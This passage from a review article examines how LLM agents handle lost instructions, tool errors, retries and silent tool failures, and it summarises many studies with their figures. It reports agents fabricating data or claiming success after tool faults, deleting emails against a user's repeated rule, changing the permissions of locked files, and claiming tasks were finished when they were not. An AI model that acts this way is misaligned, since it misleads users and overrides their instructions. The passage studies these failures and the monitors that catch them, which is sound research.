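In a separate comparison, adding the source and date to each item raised accuracy from 37% to 90% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% for the largest. The two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated note before the model saw it brought all four to at least 95%, but this requires another part of the system to identify which note is outdated. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

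The models in this experiment are far smaller than those in current commercial agents, and they read the calendar value as fixed text in the prompt instead of looking it up. Hu and Ramachandran cite a broader test, STALE, in which the best model scored 55.2% on 400 scenarios with memories that were no longer valid, so the problem also occurs outside their set-up. It also extends beyond memory, since presenting the same false item as a document misled the three smaller models even more often than presenting it as a memory.

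*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memory stores that only add entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the entries that new facts contradicted kept accuracy up. For example, if the owner makes the bookkeeper responsible for approving reminders, the agent's store should drop the old approval rule when it adds the new one.

### Why the gap is hard to see

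A model has access only to the parts of a conversation that are in its prompt. After compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary, the model has no original to compare the summary with. If the summary omits an instruction, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing.

An agent still notices some losses because a later step needs the missing item. If a customer's address is gone, the agent finds out when it has to fill in the recipient, and it can look the address up or ask. A lost prohibition can go unnoticed because no step needs it. The agent can send reminder 311 without remembering that it shouldn't, and the mail program will confirm that the message went out. This difference helps explain why agents in Salle and colleagues' experiment could continue their work from files while the rules for doing it disappeared.

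An outside record supplies the missing comparison, but something has to trigger that comparison. Leaving this to a search often fails, as in the macarons example, and a log on disk didn't raise task scores. Wang and colleagues got much better results by taking the decision away from the agent. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the instruction, the share of obedient answers rose from about 54% with the summary alone to between 93% and 96% with the list. Asking the summarizer to pay special attention to constraints helped much less, keeping fewer than 40% of them in the chat conversations, the hardest setting.

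One weakness of the list is that the small model adds instructions but doesn't remove any. If the owner later says that reminders under $50 can go out unread, the list will contain both the old rule and the exception, and the agent has to work out which applies. The list also records only what the user said. A record of the agent's own actions also needs checking against the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that removing an error from the history without correcting it in the world can leave an agent worse off than keeping the original history.

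A model can disobey an instruction even when it has been preserved. In the inbox experiment, some agents deleted emails right after the user had repeated the rule. The delete tool ran without any approval check. If the harness had refused to delete anything until the user confirmed, the emails would have been safe even if the instruction had been lost from the summary.

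## Tool calls that return an error

A failed tool call normally returns an error message, so the agent can detect the failure, whereas it usually gets no sign that it has lost an instruction. After an error, the agent still has to decide whether to correct the call, repeat it, try another tool or stop.

### Badly formed calls

Suppose the shop's query tool expects the month as a number and the agent sends "March". The tool rejects the call with the message "month must be a number from 1 to 12". This is one of the easiest faults to repair, because the agent caused the error and the message shows how to correct it.

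Jia and colleagues injected three kinds of fault into tool calls: a wrong tool, a wrong argument (wool socks instead of a silk scarf) and a wrong format. Format errors, such as a missing bracket or a misformatted date, made the call fail as soon as a program tried to read it.

In all three systems, built-in mechanisms such as syntax checks and automatic retries responded in at least 85% of runs. They corrected the call every time they responded, and more than 61% of those runs finished the task. When the format or an argument was wrong, MetaGPT and Table-Critic generally still solved over 90% of the tasks they had solved without the fault. Camel did worse, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its lack of error trapping, but it lost a similar share of tasks under most other faults.

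A wrong argument often produces no error message, because a search for wool socks is valid even if the user asked for something else. Another part of the system then has to compare the call with the user's request.

In these experiments, a healthy model wrote the corrected call. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, damaged the model itself. Memory in modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit, so they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. The damage stayed in place for the whole run. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools over several turns, it had these effects:

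| Model | Runs with a malformed call | Of those, runs that still completed the task | Runs with a "token storm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that the change they had requested hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's schema, the formal description of the parameters it accepts, and found the mismatch.

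An undamaged Qwen3.6 completed only 56% of the AgentDojo tasks in one comparison, so the recovery rate of 24.4%, though it looks low, is nearly half of what the model might have achieved. Granite's 3.3% probably comes from very few runs. The 61.4% for Qwen3.8 seems high for damage to a single weight, and may include mistakes the model would have made anyway.

In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from one, because AgentDojo ends the run when the output contains no valid action. Discarding the output and prompting the model again might have let some of these runs continue, although the damaged model could have produced another token storm.

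### What goes wrong with real tools

Correcting the call doesn't help when the fault is in the tool. To find out which faults are common, Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified 57,240 threads, consisting of issue reports and proposed code changes. About three-quarters described no failure. For 13,824 threads, the model could identify both the kind of failure and how long it lasted:

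| Failure mode | What the agent receives | Share of failures | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% | 92% |
| Incorrect output | A valid result with the wrong content | 13.7% | 92% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call hangs | 8.2% | 85% |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong type or structure | 4.0% | 91% |
| Delayed response | A result after a long wait | 1.5% | 75% |
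| Minor mistake | A result with small errors | 1.4% | 92% |

Of the reported failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. These shares almost certainly overstate how often an agent will meet a permanent fault, because people report problems that keep happening and that they can describe how to reproduce. Hardly anyone opens an issue when a query times out and works a second later, so a server that drops one request in a hundred may cause thousands of transient faults without anyone reporting them. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat their mix of faults as a stress test. For comparison, they cite a study of 520 software faults from space missions, of which 61.4% were reliably reproducible.

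### 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in these proportions. They tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the six times larger gpt-oss-120b, in three agent frameworks, or ready-made harnesses: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the planning loop from MCP-Bench, the test suite that supplied their 25 tasks. Each pairing of model and framework attempted every task three times without the injector, three times with the injector running but changing nothing, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

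A language model scored the results out of 10. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 with the fault injector inactive to 3.23 with faults. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the combination, so most of the loss came from poor answers. Scores fell by only 19% on a unit-conversion task, since a model can convert units from memory, but by 97% on a task about current trends in games.

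The drop is so large partly because the injector left agents few ways to recover. It chose a fault at the first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to any tool. When that fault was an error message, no tool worked, so switching tools was useless, whereas many ToolMaze tasks offered another route when a tool was withdrawn. In one run, the agent said it couldn't use the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero. The 3.23 therefore measures how much of a task agents can complete without working tools more than it measures how well they recover. It also provides almost no evidence about temporary faults, because only nine of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

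### Model size and framework

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". They divided each run's score with faults by its score without them and compared this ratio between the two models. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the average score with faults was about 0.4 of the score without them, the true difference could be large in either direction.

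The larger model also had little chance to show an advantage in this experiment. The two models scored 8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs without faults, so the tasks barely separated them, and even a better model can do little when every tool is broken. The larger model completed fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but the interval for this difference includes zero (−0.2 to 9.3 percentage points), and about half of the difference was also present without faults.

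The evidence for an effect of the framework is a little stronger. With faults, agents in the MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than agents in LangChain (interval 0.01 to 1.86), and agents in OpenAI's framework lost 0.84 points more (interval −0.08 to 1.77). However, the first interval barely excludes zero, the second includes it, and Iannillo and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

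The MCP-Bench loop also encountered more faults, averaging 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's framework, because it makes many more tool calls. This doesn't fully explain the ranking, since OpenAI's framework encountered the fewest faults but lost nearly as much as the MCP-Bench loop. LangChain's advantage may come partly from plausible answers with little or no support from tools, which it gave in 14 of its 150 runs with faults, compared with nine for OpenAI's framework and four for the MCP-Bench loop. LangChain gave just as many such answers in runs without faults, but tool failures don't affect them.

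The clearest difference between the frameworks is in what agents did straight after a failed call:

| Framework | Called the same tool | Called another tool | Made no more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% |

The MCP-Bench loop prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, so the natural next step after an error is to try another tool. In the other two frameworks, the run ends as soon as the model replies with text only, so the model can easily give up on the tools and answer.

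Some agents didn't give up when they should have. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 12 retries. Iannillo and colleagues write that agents universally treated failures as transient, but nearly half the failed calls in two of the frameworks led to no further call. The reasoning they quote also suggests that agents suspected their own parameters and changed them, which is the right response to a malformed call but useless when a server denies access. After calls to all three of its tools were refused, one agent wrote "perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop" and then kept calling them until it ran out of turns.

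### What retrying can achieve

If each retry clears a transient fault half the time, as in Kaynar and colleagues' test environment, three retries clear 87.5% of transient faults and no permanent ones. If a share *p* of all faults is permanent, three retries therefore clear 0.875 × (1 − *p*) of all faults. The probability that a failed call has a permanent fault rises from *p* after the first failure to *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.125) after three failed retries, by Bayes' rule.

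| Permanent share of all faults | Cleared by three retries | Chance that a fault still there is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 47% |
| 50% | 44% | 89% |
| 91.3% | 8% | 99% |

The last row uses Iannillo and colleagues' mix of faults and counts intermittent faults as transient, which favors retrying. Even so, retrying is nearly pointless with that mix. If only one fault in ten is permanent, which may be more realistic for a busy web service, three retries solve most problems, and a few more can be worthwhile before giving up.

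The calculation assumes that each retry is independent. If a server is down for five minutes, three retries within two seconds will all fail, so programs often wait longer after each attempt. The calculation also assumes that repeating the call is safe, which isn't true of a payment that timed out but may have gone through.

*AgentCheck* found that retrying failed calls helps with some kinds of fault but not others. Its weakest agent, based on a Llama model, handled as few as three in ten timeouts and similar errors correctly, but it handled all of them when a program automatically retried failed calls. Retrying didn't help with out-of-date data, where the agent passed only three or four of ten cases. However, *AgentCheck* alters just one response per run, so even its "permission denied" error goes away on the second call, which rarely happens with real permission errors.

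### Retries the agent never sees

When a program retries failed calls automatically, the fault may never reach the model. This is usually good for the user, but it can make a test of the model misleading.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or server error. They found that most models did almost as well with these faults as without them, and concluded that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully".

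Their published pseudocode suggests that the program around the tool handled most of the faults. When a fault occurs, the program retries up to three times before it returns anything to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The other 89.5% of faults never reach the agent. Since faults occur in 20% of calls, the agent sees an error in only 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105).

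In a task with ten tool calls, an agent would have an 89% chance of encountering at least one fault without these hidden retries, compared with 19% with them. When the agent does encounter a fault, repeating the call works 97.9% of the time, because the program draws a new random number for every call. Almost any model would probably score close to the maximum under these conditions. The test shows that a simple retry program can protect an agent from short outages, but it gives very little evidence about what a model does with an error message.

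### How the error reaches the model

When an error does reach the model, its wording isn't the only thing that matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested where in the conversation an error should appear. They distinguish four kinds of error by the right response:

| Error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the call |
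| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the call |
| Unrecoverable | The service denies access | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

Normally the error appears only in the tool's result. When transient errors were reported this way, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. These models retried too little, unlike the agents in Iannillo and colleagues' longest loops, which retried far too much.

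Woo and colleagues then replaced the failed call and its result with a note, added to the user's request, that described the failure and recommended an action, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed". With the note, the five models responded correctly to transient and fixable errors almost every time. However, these scores measure how well a model follows advice, because the note contains the answer.

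This version, in which the note replaces the failed call, had a serious side effect on Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the ordinary form, but after only 2% in this version. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped correctly in 0 of 60 cases, even when the note also said "Do not call any tool again". It stopped correctly in 59 of 60 when the note was moved to a new user message after the failed call. Llama-3.3-70B also stopped every time when the failed call was kept and the note followed in a new message. Outside the Llama family, the two versions did about equally well on average.

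Woo and colleagues built the better version into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine had to detect and classify errors itself. On ToolMaze, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The gain came mostly from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%. The engine gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the errors and none for most of the rest. A program given the exact fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points, so tools that clearly report the type of error would probably help further. On Kraishan's tasks, which are scored on the final state after several turns, the engine's advice made no measurable difference.

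The notes also reduced fabrication in a small test with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service that denied access, and it made 12 attempts across two models. With the notes, it reported the problem every time after a single request. Without them, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a results file in five, despite having no data.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

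Recording a failed call can also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failed calls contained mistakes such as a misspelled tool name or a missing argument, so repeating them could never work.

Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call with that of three alternatives, including the correct one. The failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the model's context. When the models always output the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

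To find out why, Gumaan also tested a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

log *P*(after error) − log *P*(before) = [log *P*(after neutral reply) − log *P*(before)] + [log *P*(after error) − log *P*(after neutral reply)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the conversation, and the second is the effect of learning that the call failed. For the largest model, these were 11.67 and 2.24, so most of the increase came from copying. The error message also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. Across all the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test with faulty programs, error messages slightly reduced repetition, but copying increased it by much more.

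Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect on repetition. Deleting the attempt altogether was worst, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as keeping the ordinary record. Deletion gives the model the same prompt again, and a model that always chooses the most likely output will then produce the same call.

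The effect was weaker in larger models. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan warns against using it as a prediction. The larger models in Woo and colleagues' study usually had the opposite problem with transient errors, so copying may matter little for them. For small models, copying is another reason to doubt that retries are independent. Gumaan cites an analysis of software tasks in which assuming independence overstated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

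## Tool results that look right but are wrong

When the shop's query tool returns only 500 of the 740 March orders without notice, the call looks like a success, so nothing prompts the agent to retry, change the call or stop. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure by three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user learns of the limitation. The same 500 rows are therefore a silent failure if the owner wants a total, but not if they only want a few sample orders.

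These faults are common in ordinary services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested the APIs of 15 public research databases. When a query contained a plausible but wrong filter name, ten databases ignored the filter at least once and returned a success code with the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 databases they could check for missing records, six returned fewer than the query requested without reporting an error. Three databases ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as an invalid date.

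### Who notices a wrong value

Kraishan measured how often agents notice such faults, using 24 tasks in which agents work with simulated file systems, share trading, travel bookings and other services. Each faulted trial had one fault, and later calls worked normally. In the silent fault, the call succeeded but returned a result with a number changed by 20% to 60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced. The three explicit faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models and analysed 1,694, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred.

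| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall. The three explicit faults require different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often, which suggests they were mainly reacting to the error message.

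The 58.8% for wrong values overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. If they report unrelated problems equally often when a value is wrong, they noticed the wrong value in only about 44% of trials (0.268 + 0.732 × 0.44 ≈ 0.59). The same rough correction gives 88% for explicit errors.

Agents couldn't have caught every wrong value, though. A fuel level higher than the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, and so is a list that has lost an item since the previous call. But a share price that is 20% too high looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen another price. So in some of the trials where agents missed the fault, they probably had no evidence against the value. He and colleagues designed their test to distinguish these cases from those where the agent did have evidence.

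Agents also miss faults when the result itself contains the evidence. In *AgentCheck*, five agents had to find India's current population, and the injector replaced the tool's answer with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three agents reported it as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. All five agents did worst on faults in the data, such as out-of-date or empty results, and the best of them handled only 29 of 40 such cases correctly.

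### Why recovery needs two fault-free runs

Kraishan counts a trial as recovered if the simulated environment ends in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Any lasting difference counts as a mismatch, so even two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials recovered, which is about three percentage points lower and could easily be chance. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

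The baseline also varies between models. Two fault-free runs matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking, but only 41.7% of the time for three other models. An experiment that used a single fault-free run as its reference would make these three look much more fragile than they are.

The recovery rate after a wrong value is not very reassuring either, because it reflects only the state of the environment. An agent that reads a false account balance and repeats it to the user changes nothing in the environment, so the trial can count as recovered even though the user has been misled.

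When an agent noticed a fault, its odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high as when it missed a fault of the same kind. The ratio fell to 1.3 once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, and at that size it could be chance. The overall recovery rates were almost identical, at 55.6% of trials when the agent noticed and 55.7% when it didn't, but this comparison is misleading because wrong values were the faults that agents missed most, and they rarely changed the end state.

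### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

Three of Kraishan's six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Kraishan compared each with a sibling from the same family that doesn't do this, on the same tasks and faults. The table gives the reasoning model's result minus its sibling's, in percentage points:

| Family | Treated the result as a problem | Changed its next action | Recovered |
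|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Overall, the reasoning models noticed fewer faults but were more likely to try something different, and they recovered about as often. Much of the difference comes from Qwen. For Claude, the difference in how often the models noticed faults disappeared under another reasonable analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run.

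Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model come up with alternatives more than it helps the model check results. But the pattern may also come from how Kraishan measured noticing. An agent counted as noticing a fault only if it mentioned the fault after the tool result, so a reasoning model that spotted a problem in its private reasoning and changed course without comment would produce the same pattern.

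Kraishan also tried adding a prompt instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. The two Claude models noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A short warning had helped in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, but Kraishan points out that the model there only had to judge a single output when asked. In Kraishan's tasks, the models had to notice the problem while working on something else.

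### Fabrication and honest failure

An agent that doesn't notice a wrong value may pass it on to the user as fact. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often this happens with real files, real databases and a local web server. Each of their 30 tasks has a known answer and another way to reach it. Four agents attempted the tasks under nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. A language model graded each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

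| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so success rates alone don't show the most important difference between them.

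The kind of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
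| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Truncated data led to the most fabrication for every agent, including DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. The 38.3% average probably understates the danger, because in 17 of the 324 runs with this fault the agent never made the affected call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, their fabrication rate was 56%.

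Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends more on the kind of fault than on the model. This is true of their data, but neither factor explains much, since the kind of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. The grade "fabricated" also covers any wrong figure, so some answers with that grade may be mistakes that the agents would have made without a fault.

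### Half the rows

In one example, the true revenue is $48,750, but a truncated read returns only half the rows. The agent adds them up correctly and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", which is $16,750 too low.

Every number in this answer matches the data the agent had, but the phrase "across all rows" is false. The data was truncated, and the agent had no evidence that it had received every row. As with the shop's 500 rows, adding up the rows again would only confirm the total, and repeating the call would return truncated data again. The agent needed a different source of evidence, such as a row count from another tool.

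Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds an answer on it. To test whether the data's content was responsible, they ran 27 of the tasks with the fault at the same point, in the same tool and for the same duration, and changed only what the tool returned:

| Returned content | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
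| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A message denying access | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Honest failures hardly changed, so nearly all the extra fabrications with partial data replaced correct answers. An agent that is denied the data has a reason to look for another route, which existed in these tasks, but an agent with half the data has no obvious reason to keep looking. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial. For the smallest Llama model, the rates were much closer, at 37% and 33%.

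Agents can also fabricate results when they have no data. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that fails to download a file, invents the contents, saves them and reports success. The saved file looks normal to anyone who opens it, so the explicit download fault has become a silent one.

### Why agents that retried rarely fabricated

One might expect agents to fabricate out of something like desperation, after repeated retries have used up most of their steps. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed, in runs with persistent faults:

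| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

This doesn't mean that retrying prevents fabrication. A truncated result never fails visibly, so runs with truncated data, which often contain fabrications, tend to end up in the top row. An access denial, by contrast, makes it clear that the agent has no data. The agent may retry several times, but it has little to build a false answer from. Among runs with these denials, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

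Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated calls that had returned truncated or malformed data. Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating helped. It shouldn't have helped much in this experiment, since the data stayed faulty. Repeating a call does help when a silent fault clears by itself. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults that affected only the first call, Dip and colleagues reached 60.4% success by sending every call twice and using the second result. But this method also duplicates any bookings or payments the calls make.

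### Reasoning, honesty and permission to repair

When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. Honest failures fell by about as much as fabrications rose, so the written reasoning seems to have helped the agents recognise when they didn't have a correct answer. When the data was truncated, removing the reasoning raised fabrication from 38% to 52%.

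The two experiments compare different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. Kraishan compared reasoning models with sibling models that could still write out their reasoning in their messages, and told all of them to work step by step. Kraishan recorded whether the agent mentioned a problem, while Kaynar and colleagues graded its final answer. Most of Kraishan's faulted trials also involved explicit errors, whereas reasoning should affect fabrication most when errors are silent. Some written reasoning may therefore help a lot while more of it adds little. Neither study found that reasoning made a clear difference to how often outcomes were correct.

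Instructing agents to report when data is unavailable and never invent a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction worked best with explicit faults, such as a denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With truncated data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that doesn't detect the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

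Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a much larger effect from a more specific instruction. They forced a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call a tool that never returned a usable value. With an ordinary prompt, 14.10% of answers were dishonest, meaning the model either asserted a value it couldn't know or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when it reported success but replaced the value with the word "REDACTED" in brackets. Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Instructions to check the result that didn't give the model a word for reporting failure were several times less effective.

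Every result in this test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done perfectly. The test therefore can't show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data. The extra line probably wouldn't have helped with the $32,000 total, since those rows looked usable. When Sethi and colleagues visibly cut a response off before the requested value, only 3.5% of answers were dishonest, so truncation seems dangerous mainly when the remaining data looks complete.

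Some agents can also repair the fault itself if they are allowed to. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions of a locked file. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from zero to 4.2%. Changing the permissions is a good recovery if the file was locked by accident, but it bypasses a safeguard if somebody locked the file on purpose. The experiment doesn't test whether agents can tell the difference.

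### A monitor that checks the answer

The most effective measure in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues was a monitor that combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, with checks written in code. Once an error had appeared, Claude followed the agent's steps and could send it advice. The monitor then checked the final answer in four ways:

1. Code looked for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and objected if it found none of them.
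2. If the answer contained no figure, the monitor asked the agent to state its result.
3. If the answer was a sum, an average or a count, code recalculated it from the rows that the agent had retrieved.
4. Claude checked whether the agent had answered the question the user asked.

After the monitor objected, the agent could revise its answer once. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama agents gained most, perhaps partly because their advice came from a much better model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. An earlier version of the monitor, in which a model only judged whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

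With truncated data, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the fourth check didn't lower it at all. This is partly because the monitor became active after an error, and truncated data produces none. In 224 of 324 runs it never intervened. Even if it checked every answer, it would recalculate the revenue from the rows the agent had received, get $32,000 and accept the answer as correct. The missing $16,750 doesn't appear in any tool output, so no comparison with those outputs can find it.

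Checks like these are more useful when they provide new evidence about whether the result is correct. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that build objects in computer-aided design software. When agents had a single attempt, they claimed to be done in 22 of 156 cases where the object was valid but didn't meet the requirements. When they had to measure the object before claiming to be done, the number fell to five.

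A check can also give false reassurance if it covers the wrong thing. In one case from Liu and colleagues, agents handled information that was physically impossible because of the locations involved. Some agents ran a verification tool that checked only the timing. When the information passed, they accepted the result and reported full confidence. None of the eleven models questioned the locations.

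### Looking for missing rows with more queries

Dip and colleagues found a way to detect some silent faults without knowing the right answer. Their harness, SilentGuard, sends extra queries and tests whether the results fit together. For two conditions *A* and *B*, a correct tool must satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

where *N* is the number of matching records. Suppose the owner had refunded 40 of the shop's 740 March orders. A tool that works properly would count 40 refunded orders and 700 others, which add up to 740. A tool that stops at 500 would count 40 refunded orders, 500 others and 500 in total. Since 40 + 500 is not 500, the harness knows that something is wrong, though it still doesn't know that the answer is 740.

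They tested this on a catalogue of 400 records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a number, so they couldn't inspect the records themselves. The faults were permanent. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a wrong count:

| Model | No check | Warning after a failed check | Warning and permission to answer "unknown" | Harness withholds the count |
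|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The three GPT-5.6 models are much stronger than the agents in the other two experiments, but they were fooled just as easily. They could have discovered the fault only by thinking of extra queries, so this doesn't show that they ignored visible evidence. The second column of results is more worrying, because the open-weight models usually reported the count even when warned that it had failed a check. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, so they had registered it to some extent. Allowing them to say that they couldn't determine the count reduced wrong answers a lot on average, but the rate ranged from 0% for one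 model to 59% for another.

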